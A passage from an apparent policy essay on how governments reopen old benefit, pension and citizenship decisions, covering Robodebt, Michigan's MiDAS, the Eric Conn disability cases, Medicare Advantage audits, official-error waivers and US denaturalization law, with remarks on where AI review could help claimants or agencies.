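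A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages this way would need a change in the law. Officials then left the warning out of the proposal to the cabinet. The inquiry also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government had expected to save about A$4.8 billion, but by the commission's account the scheme cost it about A$565 million more than it brought in.

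The government used to have six years, in general, to sue for a benefit debt. Parliament abolished that limit from January 2017, just as the scheme was expanding, and one of the commission's 57 recommendations was to restore it. A six-year limit would have spared people from having to explain their oldest payments, though averaging would still have been unlawful.

### MiDAS: silence as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with their employers' records, including for claims that were some years old. When the two didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to reply.

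The agency sent many of these questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If someone didn't reply, or gave an answer that the rules didn't accept, the system could rule that they had committed fraud without any employee reading the file. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread the earnings an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks, which made people who had worked for only part of the quarter look dishonest.

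When Michigan labeled an overpayment as fraud, it could charge a penalty of four times the amount on top of repayment. Someone accused of fraudulently taking $1,500 could owe $7,500 plus 12 percent interest, which the state could collect from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and then reviewed the old ones. It first reported that 93 percent of 22,427 such findings were wrong. In a fuller review, it reversed about 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone between October 2013 and August 2015, and about 44 percent of another 22,589 in which employees had played some part.

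The fraud findings had a precision of about 15 percent when no employee was involved and 56 percent when one was. Human involvement clearly helped, but wrongly labeling nearly half of the accused as frauds is still very bad. Some people whose cases were reversed did owe money, because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake. The data match could therefore reveal a real overpayment without showing whether the person had meant to cheat.

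Michigan refunded about $21 million, and the people it had accused also sued for damages. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state first argued that they had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the deadline for giving notice of a claim ran from when the agency took a person's money, not from when it sent the fraud notice. Two of the three named plaintiffs had therefore met the deadline, but the third had not. In 2022 the court ruled four to three that the plaintiffs could seek damages from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights, and Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

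In 2019, a federal appeals court refused to dismiss claims against individual agency officials, because the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property was already well established. MiDAS formally provided for a letter and a reply period, but these offered little protection because the agency acted when no reply came, without checking that anyone had received the letter.

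### The Conn cases: reopening awards after a lawyer's fraud

Eric Conn, a Kentucky lawyer, won disability benefits for thousands of people. He bribed David Daugherty, an administrative law judge who decided benefit claims for the Social Security Administration (SSA). Daugherty assigned Conn's cases to himself and approved them. Conn's office filled in forms about clients' ability to work, and four doctors then signed them.

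Two of the agency's employees raised concerns about Daugherty in 2006. The agency's inspector general identified 1,787 of Conn's former clients in July 2014 but told the agency to wait. On 12 May 2015, the inspector general gave the agency permission to go ahead, and six days later the agency wrote to about 1,500 people to say that it had to decide their cases again.

The agency ordinarily has to prove fraud or similar fault to reopen an old case. Here it used a much broader power, under a separate statute that requires it to *redetermine* an award immediately when it has "reason to believe" that fraud was involved in the application. It must also disregard evidence if it has reason to believe that fraud was involved in providing it. This can happen even if the person receiving the benefit knew nothing about the fraud.

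The agency first reread the files without the four doctors' evidence. About 250 files still contained enough evidence to support the award, and those people kept their benefits without a hearing. The others had to show that they had been disabled when Daugherty decided their cases, seven to ten years earlier for those who later sued.

The agency suspended payments to hundreds of them in May 2015. It restored the payments until each person could have a hearing, but the Associated Press (2018) reported that a few people had killed themselves by then. Their relatives blamed the stress of losing the checks.

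Amy Jo Hicks was one of the people who sued. One of the four doctors had reported examining her for three and a half hours and measuring her IQ at 69. The inspector general had questioned only the pre-filled forms, but the agency also excluded the examination reports, and her file contained no other IQ test. Without the doctor's report, a new judge found that her mental condition limited her only mildly. She lost her benefits and received a letter claiming that she owed $62,000.

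The excluded evidence was hard to replace. Strickler (2019) found in *In Appalachia, A Lawyer's Vast Fraud Dogs Destitute Clients* that many clients had no regular doctor or health insurance and had given Conn whatever records they had. A former Conn employee said the office routinely didn't send medical records to the agency once Daugherty had a case. After a newspaper exposed the two men in 2011, Conn had more than 26,000 pounds of paper shredded. The agency's delay thus gave him years to destroy evidence that his clients would later need.

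Strickler reports that about 800 people lost their benefits in the first round of hearings and 700 kept them, so slightly more than half of those who needed a hearing lost. The agency told the Associated Press that about 53 percent of 1,800 people had received at least partly favorable decisions. The two accounts are consistent if the agency's figure includes the 250 or so people it cleared on paper without a hearing, since 700 plus 250 is 950, or 53 percent of 1,800. In early 2018 the agency prepared to notify another 1,965 people that it would review their awards.

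### What Hicks and the other claimants won

Eleven former clients, including Hicks, challenged the process. In *Hicks et al. v. Comm'r of Soc. Sec* (2018), a divided federal appeals court held that the agency had violated their constitutional right to due process. The agency had to give a factual basis for its belief that a report was fraudulent and let people contest that belief before a neutral decision-maker.

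The agency argued that the hearings were already fair because people could submit other evidence. The majority replied that the excluded reports were many people's only hope of keeping their benefits. It also gave little weight to the argument that more hearings would cause delay, since the agency had waited nearly ten years to begin. It found the agency's rules arbitrary because people could have objected to the exclusion of their evidence if SSA staff had first suspected the fraud, but could not because the inspector general had made the referral.

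The claimants won only in part. The court agreed that the agency could redetermine an award without first proving fraud. It also found that the agency had broken its duty to act "immediately", but that it could still review awards years late, even though claimants who miss a deadline often lose their rights.

Judge Rogers dissented, arguing that people have a right to benefits they qualify for but no right to avoid a second review. He said the excluded reports would have carried little weight anyway, because they came from doctors who had seen the claimants only once. Proof of a conspiracy between the lawyer, the judge and the doctors gave reason to doubt every report, and a client who knew nothing about the scheme could hardly show that a particular report was sound. Investigators would therefore, he reasoned, spend their time testifying at hearings that would rarely change a result.

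He also thought the majority exaggerated the harm. Five of the seven plaintiffs who had applied for new benefits had received them, and the agency had waived the debts of 98 percent of the Conn clients who asked. That figure leaves out anyone who didn't know about waivers, or was too ill or frightened to apply for one, and so still had the debt. Johnny McIntosh, another former client, told Strickler that the agency had at one point claimed he owed $70,085.05. He was by then living in a relative's cabin without electricity.

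Even people with a right to a new hearing needed something to live on until it took place. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky ordered the agency to restore benefits to about 27 claimants in the meantime (*In re Various Social Security Cases Affected by the Sixth Circuit Decision*).

Under the new procedure in the Social Security Administration's *Implementation of the Hicks Acquiescence Ruling (Sixth Circuit)* (2020), people receive the inspector general's sworn statement and can object to it in writing. They can ask to question an investigator if they explain why that is necessary. They can also use papers that court-appointed receivers recovered from Conn's office. But the judge may infer fraud from a doctor's conviction or from a pattern in other cases, so Rogers was probably right that many people would find the belief hard to rebut.

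A settlement in January 2023 let about 500 people who had not appealed in time ask for new hearings. In August 2024 the commissioner of the Social Security Administration (2024) wrote to Senator Mitch McConnell that the agency would stop collecting debts from the fraud scheme and refund what it had already collected. The agency also dropped the hearings of people who had died. Court orders had by then restored benefits to about 230 of the people who had lost them, according to ABC News' *Ex-clients of Social Security fraudster Eric Conn won't owe back payments*.

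Hicks had her second hearing in May 2023 and lost again. She appealed, and the agency eventually conceded that she had been disabled all along. In December 2025, Judge Bush ordered the agency to award the benefits in *Hicks v. Commissioner of Social Security*. The agency had already waived her debt and approved a new application, so the only payment still in dispute was a little over $600 for August 2023.

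The evidence that decided her case came from a hospital, not from Conn's doctors. In September 2007, after a car accident, the hospital had diagnosed "severe emphysema" and recorded wheezing, coughing and shortness of breath. The judge at her second hearing called the emphysema "non-severe" and wrote that the records showed no such symptoms.

This partly supports Rogers, who had argued that other medical records could show whether someone was disabled, but it undermines his confidence that the hearings would get the answer right. A language model could help catch this kind of mistake, because the diagnosis was in the file and a person could check it in a minute. But the same model would not have helped Hicks argue that her IQ test was genuine if its instructions were to ignore everything from a suspect doctor.

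Bush declined to rule on her other complaints, including whether the agency should presume that someone who is disabled today was also disabled earlier. That presumption would have helped people with lasting conditions whose old records no longer exist.

### Medicare Advantage: when the debtor is an insurer

Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people. It pays more for members with serious diagnoses, so an insurer can receive too much by reporting illnesses that the medical records don't support. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, checks for this years later by asking for the records of a sample of members. If no valid record supports a diagnosis, CMS treats the extra payment as an overpayment.

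Missing proof leads to a debt here too. But an insurer has lawyers, staff who manage records, and contracts with the doctors who wrote them. Its own claim for payment also depended on the diagnosis, so it is more reasonable to expect the insurer to keep the proof.

In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit payment years 2018 to 2024 on a fast schedule. It planned to expand its team of medical coders, who check diagnoses against patients' records, from about 40 to about 2,000, and to support them with AI. It also gave insurers three months instead of five to submit records, and let them submit up to two records for each audited diagnosis instead of five.

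CMS's audits for 2011 to 2013 had found overpayment rates of 5 to 8 percent, but Ferraina (2026) acknowledged in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* that the agency had made no significant recovery for any year after 2007. Federal estimates put the overpayments from unsupported diagnoses at around $17 billion a year.

After insurers objected to the new schedule, CMS restored the two months it had cut. Ferraina, who headed CMS's audit group, also promised to publish a calendar and to start new rounds about three months apart. CMS kept the two-record limit on the ground that one valid record is enough. By contrast, unemployed people in Michigan who were accused of fraud had ten days to respond and nobody to negotiate more time for them.

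Ferraina also said that the AI will support the coders and that CMS will test it fully before using it in audits. Certified human coders will make every decision about a medical record that could lead to an overpayment finding. This rules out a process like MiDAS, in which the computer alone made the finding. It leaves open how much of each record a coder will read if the software has already highlighted a page, and whether the software will search as thoroughly for evidence that supports a diagnosis as for gaps in that evidence.

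The largest dispute was over *extrapolation*, in which an auditor applies the error found in a sample to all of an insurer's members. Suppose CMS checks 200 of a plan's 50,000 members and finds that it overpaid $60,000 for them, an average of $300 each. The insurer would owe $60,000 without extrapolation and $15 million with it, before any allowance for sampling error. Extrapolation also multiplies the auditors' mistakes, so one wrong finding of $3,000 would add $750,000 to the debt.

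A 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate audit findings for payment years 2018 onward and abolished a deduction known as the fee-for-service adjuster. CMS sets insurers' rates using data from traditional Medicare, which also contains unsupported diagnoses, so insurers argue that they should repay only errors beyond that background level.

On 25 September 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana, because the government had not properly followed the procedure for public notice and comment, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025). The government could continue its 2019 audits of about 550 contracts, but it could not extrapolate and had to apply the adjuster, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*.

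The government appealed in November 2025. The case was still before the appeals court on 30 March 2026, when a group of scholars filed the *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (2026) to support the government. On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed new rules with further changes to the audits, which it thinks could recover an average of about $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

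The inspector general of the US health department also audits these insurers. Two of its audits found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to plans run by Humana and UnitedHealthcare, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). With sums this large, careful human review of old records is affordable. Insurers also have good reason to contest the results, whereas a benefit claimant with a debt of $600 will often find it easier to pay.

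### Universal Credit: from a current check to an old debt

In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was running a live test of a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes, and is paid monthly. Staff normally begin a review by asking for documents such as recent bank statements and checking whether the person still qualifies.

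The same documents can also lead staff to re-examine earlier payments. Suppose a claimant's savings rose above the £16,000 limit in January 2024, and staff notice this in November 2026. The check is routine if the department only stops the award, but if it also recalculates the 34 payments from January 2024 to October 2026, it reopens past decisions. At £400 a month, the claimant would then owe £13,600. British rules allow the department to revise an old award at any time if it was based on a mistake of fact in the claimant's favor.

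A test that counts only the claims that staff correct would not show this difference. The department could report separately how many reviews changed future payments, how many created debts for past payments, and how far back those debts went.

A claimant flagged by a model that ranks claims by risk also has little specific to respond to. After a data match, the department can ask about one employer or one bank account, but after a high risk score, staff may ask for everything. If a claimant doesn't supply the information, the department can suspend payments and later end the award, even if the claim was correct.

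The burden may also fall unevenly. In an internal analysis released in 2024, the department found that an earlier model, used to detect fraud in requests for advance payments, wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. That model had a different task, so its results don't show that the new one is biased, but they are a good reason to publish the same analysis for the new one.

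### Can AI help people reply?

Requiring people to prove old facts is easiest to defend when they know what happened and can easily show it. Someone who hid a bank account shouldn't benefit because the agency can't find the statements. But in Robodebt and the Conn cases, many people had done nothing wrong and no longer had the documents, or had never had them. The government agency chose to ask years later, and it can often get payslips from an employer or records from a hospital more easily than a sick or poor person can.

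Cheap AI can still do a lot for the person who gets the letter. A chatbot can explain the letter in plain language, work out the deadline, list useful documents and draft a reply. It could have shown the unemployed man in the Robodebt example that his yearly income didn't prove what he earned in any particular fortnight. It could also have compared the judge's decision in Hicks's case with her hospital records and found the contradiction.

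People had to do this work for Conn's former clients. The Associated Press counted 136 volunteer lawyers in the first round of hearings, and nine lawyers from one firm later spent more than 1,880 hours on related cases, Strickler found. AI might have let each volunteer help more people, but it could not have restored the shredded files. Before the 2018 ruling, even a perfect argument that a doctor's report was genuine would have failed, because the agency refused to consider it.

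AI also can't help people who never see the letter, as happened to many in Michigan. Others may have no internet access or be too ill to use a chatbot. The people who use AI best could be those who would have managed without it, and the remaining debts would then fall mostly on the people least able to contest them.

Current research measures only parts of this. In the test on Colorado unemployment cases described earlier, AI systems usually failed to notice when essential facts were missing. A claimant's chatbot with the same weakness could write a confident reply without asking for the essential document. In a 2024 field study, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave AI tools to legal aid workers, most of whom reported getting more done, but the study did not establish whether more clients kept their benefits.

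A better test would offer AI help to a random half of the people who receive overpayment letters. Researchers could compare how many in each half replied in time, how many wrong debts the agency canceled, and how long the replies took. They should count everyone who got a letter, including those who never opened the chatbot. The agency could run the same experiment with a simpler remedy, having its staff obtain the old payslips or medical records before they write to anyone.

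## Who bears the loss when the authority made the mistake

Sometimes a flag correctly identifies an overpayment that the agency's own staff caused. This is *official error*, a mistake made by the authority and not by the person the decision concerns.

Suppose a school cook receives a benefit that tops up her low wage. She reports her hours correctly, but a clerk enters the wrong rate. From January 2016 to December 2018 the agency overpays her by about 167 a month, or 6,000 in all, and she spends the extra money on rent and food. An AI review finds the mistake at the end of 2025, seven years after the last overpayment.

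The decision was clearly wrong. If she still received the benefit, the agency would have a good case for paying the correct rate from next month. But she might be entitled to keep the 6,000. An authority often answers three separate questions in a single letter: whether a decision was wrong, whether the authority may change it for the future, and whether the person must return past payments.

### Two European rulings

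Maria Moskal had worked for thirty years at a Polish telephone company when she applied for an early-retirement pension for parents of seriously ill children. Her seven-year-old son had asthma, and a specialist certified that he needed her constant care. The social security board approved the pension in August 2001. She resigned two days later and received a pensioner's card marked "valid indefinitely". Ten months later, after one of its doctors examined the boy's full medical record, the board decided that he had never been ill enough to qualify and stopped the pension.

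In *Case of Moskal v. Poland* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that authorities must be able to correct their mistakes, even negligent ones, because otherwise some people would keep benefits that others had been refused under the same rules. But by four votes to three, it found that Poland had placed an excessive burden on Moskal. She had lost her only income almost overnight, and it took three years of proceedings to get a replacement benefit worth about half as much. The benefits board had not asked her to repay what she had already received, so the dispute concerned only future payments. The court awarded her €15,000.

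The three dissenting judges objected that this would force Poland to keep paying for its error. They pointed out that three Polish courts had reviewed the case and that the replacement benefit was backdated. But they said they would readily have found it disproportionate to make her repay the earlier pension.

That issue arose in *Case of Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018). Ilinka Čakarević lost her job in 1995. With two more months of work, she would have reached 25 years and been entitled to unemployment benefit until she found a new job. She was also too ill to work. In 1997 the employment office extended her benefit, about €59 a month, "until further notice". The law allowed only twelve more months, but the decision didn't mention this limit, and the office kept paying her for almost three years after the twelve months ended. It then demanded that she repay about €2,600, and later demanded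 interest as well.

The court ruled unanimously for Čakarević. It held that people should normally be able to rely on a final decision if they did nothing to cause the mistake. An authority may revoke such a decision for the future, but it usually needs weighty reasons to undo it for the past. Croatia had made her bear the whole cost of its error, although she had spent the money on basic needs and had no income or bank account. Even paying in the sixty instalments she was offered would have put her subsistence at risk.

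The best argument for this approach is that the authority controls the forms, the training and the computers, so it can prevent the error far more easily than the person can detect it. It can also spread the loss among taxpayers. If a million of them share the cook's 6,000, each pays less than one cent. But thousands of such errors add up, and some of those taxpayers are as poor as she is. The court also weighed Čakarević's health and poverty, so her case does not guarantee that a wealthier person could keep the money.

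### Repayment unless the person is blameless and in need

The US Social Security Administration starts from the opposite position, that people should return overpayments. It waives the debt only if the person was not at fault and one of several listed conditions holds. The main two in its *When waiver may be applied and how to process the request* (2025) are that recovery would defeat the purpose of the benefit or that it would be "against equity and good conscience". Recovery would defeat the purpose if, for example, the person needs the income for ordinary living expenses.

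The equity test can protect someone who changed their life because of the award. In an example from the Social Security Administration's *Against equity and good conscience defined*, a man gives up his job after the agency awards him a pension. Three years later the agency discovers that he never had the required insurance record, and he is too old to get the job back. He can keep the payments. Wrong official advice about the law can also excuse a person from repaying money they accepted because of it, whatever their finances.

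This rule reserves public money for people who need it. Someone with ample savings can return 6,000 without hardship, and other taxpayers may reasonably object if that person keeps it. The rule's weakness is that the Social Security Administration decides on a waiver only if the person requests one. If the person asks within 30 days of a proper notice, the agency cannot start collecting until it has made an initial decision.

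### Repayment unless the person acted in good faith

Under Australia's main social security rule, described in the Department of Social Services' *Waiver for administrative error debt*, the government must waive any part of a debt caused solely by its own mistake if the person received the money in good faith. The person does not have to prove hardship. The waiver usually applies only if the government did not raise the debt within six weeks of the first wrong payment. An agency that catches its error quickly can therefore recover the money, which gives it a reason to check new awards promptly.

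Good faith means the person did not know, and had no reason to know, that the payment was wrong. In one case, the Federal Court ruled against a woman who had asked her bank about a duplicate payment but had not contacted the benefit agency.

The word "solely" can matter even more. In the department's example, Henry reports that he has started work, but the agency fails to record his earnings. Three weeks later it sends him a notice that lists his income as zero and asks him to correct any mistake within 14 days. He doesn't reply. The government must waive the debt from before the notice, but it can recover the rest because his failure to reply contributed to it.

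The rule treats an honest person fairly without requiring a list of household expenses. But it is also generous to people who could easily repay, and it gives the agency a reason to look for a small fault by the claimant. A language model could quickly find an unanswered notice in an old file, but the file might not show whether the person had received or understood it.

### Public money that officials could not lawfully promise

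Charles Richmond, a retired US Navy welder, received a federal disability annuity and drove a school bus part-time. He asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing the annuity, and the employee gave him outdated information. Relying on the answer, he worked extra hours and lost six months of his annuity. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay him for those months. Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only as a statute allows, so an official's mistaken advice could not entitle him to payment.

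The ruling denied Richmond money he was claiming but did not order him to return any. Congress can still authorize waivers, as it did for Social Security, and the court noted that Congress had kept for itself the power to deal with hardship. The principle is meant to stop careless or corrupt officials from committing the Treasury to spending that elected representatives never approved. The majority also feared that agencies would give the public less advice if every error could cost them money.

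In Britain, the law lets the benefits department recover Universal Credit overpayments that its own staff caused, even from people who have already spent the money. The department can waive them, but guidance published by rightsnet as *Secretary of State Waiver* said that good faith alone was not a valid defence. In 2020/21 the authorities granted 29 Universal Credit waivers in Northern Ireland and at most ten in Great Britain, according to Law Centre NI's *Amendments to Discretionary Waiver Guidance* (2023). Northern Ireland's department later agreed to consider all of a person's circumstances, including health and how the overpayment arose.

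### The cook's 6,000

| Rule | What the cook would probably owe |
|---|---|
| European human rights law | Nothing, given her low wage and the agency's delay |
| US Social Security | Nothing. The four-year limit for reopening has passed. Without it, she could ask for a waiver, but might owe 6,000 if she could afford it |
| Australian waiver | Nothing, if she had no reason to suspect the error |
| Full recovery, as in Universal Credit | 6,000, unless the department waived it |

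Repaying 6,000 at 50 a month would take ten years. In Britain the usual six-year deadline for suing would have passed, but the department could still deduct money from her later benefits.

A small change in the facts can change these results. Suppose that after the first year the agency had sent her a statement showing the wrong rate, and she had overlooked an instruction to check it. Under the Australian rule, she could owe the 4,000 from the last two years. The European court would also ask whether she had contributed to the mistake, but it would probably consider how clear the statement was and how long the agency then waited.

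The rules also affect how carefully an agency makes its original decisions. Suppose a second check of each new award costs 20, including staff time, and prevents a 6,000 overpayment in one of every 200 cases. The check saves an average of 30 per award, so an agency that bears its own losses should pay for it. If the agency can later recover 60 percent of its overpayments, its expected loss without the check is only 12 per award, which is less than the check costs. The overpayments are just as large, but people like the cook bear most of the loss.

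This arithmetic assumes that public agencies respond to losses as a company would, but often they don't, because the money doesn't come out of the responsible manager's budget. Managers might also avoid losses by blaming claimants for mistakes. Still, a right to full recovery makes it profitable to search old files for the agency's own errors. Under the other rules, much of the benefit of a search comes from correcting current payments.

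### Britain's underpaid pensions

Official errors can also leave people with too little. In 2020, after complaints from pensioners and a campaign by the former pensions minister Steve Webb, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found that it had underpaid many state pensions, in some cases since 1985. Most of those affected were women. Their pensions should have gone up when a husband retired or died, or when they turned 80, but staff had often failed to increase them.

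From January 2021 the department used computer scans to find pensions at risk of underpayment, and staff then checked the records. The National Audit Office reported that year that the department expected to pay just over £1 billion to about 134,000 people, an average of almost £9,000 each. The department had planned to finish by the end of 2023 but needed about another year. By early 2025 it had found roughly 130,000 underpayments worth around £800 million. The initial estimate of staff costs was about £24 million. Even if the true cost was three times that, the department would have spent about 9 pence for each pound it returned.

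Arrears could not fully make up for the delay, because some pensioners had died and the money went to their heirs. The department was also less generous to married women whose husbands had reached pension age before 17 March 2008. These women generally had to make a claim themselves, and they could get only twelve months of arrears, however long they had gone without the money.

Another search looked for parents, mostly mothers, whose national insurance records lacked credits for years spent raising children. The tax authority wrote to hundreds of thousands of people who might be affected, but they usually had to apply for the correction. The department had estimated that about £1 billion was missing from their pensions, but by spring 2025 it had identified only about £100 million in arrears. Old records made these cases harder to find, but requiring people to apply probably also reduced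 the number of corrections.

### Carer's Allowance: when both sides make mistakes

Carer's Allowance goes to people in Britain who look after someone for at least 35 hours a week. In 2024–25 it paid £81.90 a week, and carers lost all of it in any week when they earned more than £151 after certain deductions. A carer who earned £1 too much every week for a year could therefore have to repay about £4,259.

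Carers had to report changes in their earnings, and many did not. But the department also received alerts from tax data and for years had enough staff to investigate only about half of them, so small mistakes grew into large debts. By 2024 more than 130,000 carers owed around £250 million.

Some of the debts also resulted from an official error. Carers with irregular pay can sometimes average their earnings over a longer period, which may keep them below the limit. An independent review led by Liz Sayce concluded in November 2025 that the department's guidance on averaging had been wrong since 2015. The government agreed to reassess around 200,000 cases and expected to cancel or reduce the debts of about 26,000 people.

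If that estimate is right, about 87 percent of the checks will change nothing. The search is still reasonable, because the possible debts are large and the department can do much of the work from its own records. The reassessment does not by itself help a carer who failed to report a pay rise but whose debt kept growing because the department ignored an alert. A rule that waives only errors caused solely by officials would not help them much either. It would be fairer to cancel the part of the debt that built up after the department had the information and a reasonable time to act on it.

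### Australia makes an unlawful method lawful

Like Robodebt, a practice called *income apportionment* could put Australians' earnings in the wrong benefit fortnight. Payslips often covered different dates from the benefit fortnight and did not show daily earnings, so the benefit agency spread the pay evenly over the payslip period. This method used real payslips and usually covered shorter periods than Robodebt, but the law generally did not allow it.

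The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) gives the example of a person entitled to A$526.50 over four weeks. Apportionment would have reduced this to A$463.80 and created a false overpayment of A$62.70.

Income apportionment dated back to at least 1991. According to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025), it may have affected 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion and held by about 3 million people. The average debt was 19 years old, and people had repaid 97 percent of the debts in full.

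Staff examined a sample of 970 debts and found that 63 percent relied on apportionment. They had enough evidence to recalculate 409 of those. The correct debt was lower in 272 cases, higher in 126 and unchanged in 11. The median change was less than A$100, and in more than 90 percent of cases the person still owed something.

The department said that recalculating one debt took between 7.5 and 30 hours. If 63 percent of the 5.5 million debts needed recalculating, even the lower figure would mean about 26 million hours of work, or more than 14,000 working years. The department also estimated that the process would take up about A$1.4 billion worth of time for individuals, employers, banks and community groups. By comparison, if the sample is typical, people had been overcharged by very roughly A$435 million in total.

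A language model could reduce the hours staff spend reading files, but a third of the affected debts in the sample lacked enough evidence to recalculate. Only about 5 percent of the debts that staff did recalculate had records of the exact days the person earned the money. AI review would have helped far more if it had been done when the payslips were new.

Instead, the Australian parliament changed the law. The act passed in late 2025 provides that past decisions are not invalid merely because they used income apportionment, and it allows the method in new calculations for the old period when daily records are missing. In effect, the state kept what it had overcollected through the unlawful method and offered compensation. The payments, listed in Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, depend on the size of each debt:

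| Original debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Under A$200 | The full debt |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

For many people the payment is more than they lost. Someone whose A$300 debt was A$60 too high receives A$200 without having to find an old payslip. But someone whose A$8,000 debt was A$2,000 too high receives only A$600. The amount also depends on how the agency divided the debts. The Parliamentary Library pointed out that a person with five debts of A$300 could receive A$1,000, while a person with one debt of A$15,000 would receive A$600.

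The government expected about 900,000 people to apply for payments on 1.6 million debts. It estimated the financial impact of the whole bill at A$286 million over the budget period. People who accept a payment give up related claims against the government. The scheme covers only debts from September 2003 onward, although the unlawful practice began earlier.

The delay also caused harm. Officials became aware of the problem between late 2020 and early 2021, but applications for compensation did not open until 30 January 2026. In the meantime, the government paused recovery of about 148,000 debts, which spared people from paying but left some unable to get a loan or settle a relative's estate. The department calculated that if each of about 160,000 paused cases reduced someone's quality of life by 0.5 percent, the harm would be worth A$196 million a year. That percentage is an assumption, but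 the calculation does include uncertainty as a harm.

The government contacted 159 people whose criminal cases were affected, and in November 2023 two of those convicted were serving sentences in custody. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticized the bill for not addressing such cases. A payment of A$600 would be poor compensation for a wrongful conviction, and people found guilty of fraud over their debt cannot apply for the payment.

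### Looking for money owed to people

The British pension exercise shows that an authority can search on a large scale for money it owes. But it began only after outsiders drew attention to the errors, which had by then gone on for decades. By contrast, authorities routinely use wage data to look for overpayments.

Overpayments add up to more than underpayments, which partly justifies that imbalance. For 2024–25, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it had overpaid about £9.5 billion in benefits and underpaid about £1.2 billion. If searches for both kinds of error found the same share, the search for overpayments would find almost eight times as much money. But recovering old overpayments is expensive, and some of the money comes from people who can barely afford food, whereas people who were underpaid have every reason to cooperate.

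The procedures are uneven too. An Australian agency can raise a debt without the person's consent, but people must apply for a resolution payment. The Department of Social Services (2026) warned that the payment doesn't cancel the debt and that the agency may ask people to start repaying it again. Most applicants have one year to apply, until 29 January 2027. In *Greens celebrate win on welfare debts* (2025), the Australian Greens complained that debt collection still had no legal time limit and that the government held debts dating back to the 1970s.

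AI removes one excuse for this imbalance, the cost of reading files. Once a model has checked the cook's file for overpayments, the agency can have it check for underpayments too at very little extra cost. The agency would still have to pay staff to confirm any underpayments and find money for the arrears.

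## Immigration and citizenship: losing a status already granted

When an authority reopens someone's immigration file, that person may lose the right to work, vote or stay in the country, whereas the school cook could owe at most 6,000. US law requires the government to prove a great deal before it can revoke citizenship, but sets no time limit for doing so.

### Citizenship without a deadline

Immigrants who become US citizens by applying are *naturalized*, and *denaturalization* is the court procedure for taking that citizenship back. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that grants citizenship and green cards, cannot revoke citizenship itself. It refers a case to the Justice Department, which has to persuade a federal judge.

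The government must bring a criminal case to take away someone's citizenship within ten years, but it can file a civil suit at any time, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *From Last Resort to Intimidating Enforcement Tool*. Most cases are civil. The gangster Frank Costello became a citizen in 1925 after giving his occupation as real estate, though he made his living from bootlegging. The government first sued to revoke his citizenship 27 years later, and the Supreme Court upheld the revocation in 1961.

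Civil denaturalization does not require fraud or similar fault, unlike Social Security's power to reopen awards at any time. People can also lose citizenship if they never met one of its conditions, even because of an honest mistake such as miscounting their days abroad. In *Fedorenko v. United States* (1981), a case about a former guard at a Nazi camp, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot let someone keep unlawfully obtained citizenship out of fairness, so even thirty years of good conduct since the oath is no defense. If a parent loses citizenship for lying, a child who became a citizen through that parent can lose it too.

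Green card holders have slightly more statutory protection. If someone received the card while already in the United States, the government has five years to rescind it. But most courts that have considered the question let the government seek deportation after that, on the ground that the person never qualified. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed in *Garcia v. Attorney General* (2009), holding that the five-year limit also bars those deportation cases.

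### What the government has to prove

To revoke citizenship in a civil suit, the government needs "clear, convincing, and unequivocal evidence which does not leave the issue in doubt", a far higher standard than Social Security must meet to cancel an award. But the citizen has no right to a free lawyer, and many of these cases concern events from decades ago.

If the suit alleges a lie, the lie must also have mattered to the decision. Divna Maslenjak, an ethnic Serb from Bosnia, came to the United States as a refugee. She told officials that her husband had avoided serving in the Bosnian Serb army. He had been an officer in a brigade that took part in the Srebrenica massacre. When she later applied for citizenship, she denied ever lying to an official. A jury convicted her after the judge told it that a false statement was enough, even if it had made no difference to the decision.

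The Supreme Court unanimously set the conviction aside in *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017). It held that the government must show that the illegal act played some part in her becoming a citizen. The government could do so by showing that the hidden fact disqualified her by itself, or that it would have led a reasonable official to investigate and find something that did. Even then, she could defend herself by showing that she qualified for citizenship. Without such a rule, Justice Elena Kagan wrote, new citizens would have "precious little security".

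An AI model that compares an old citizenship application with tax, travel and court records will find many discrepancies, such as a wrong address or a forgotten job. Under *Maslenjak*, most of them would be useless to a prosecutor, because the truth would not have changed the decision to grant citizenship.

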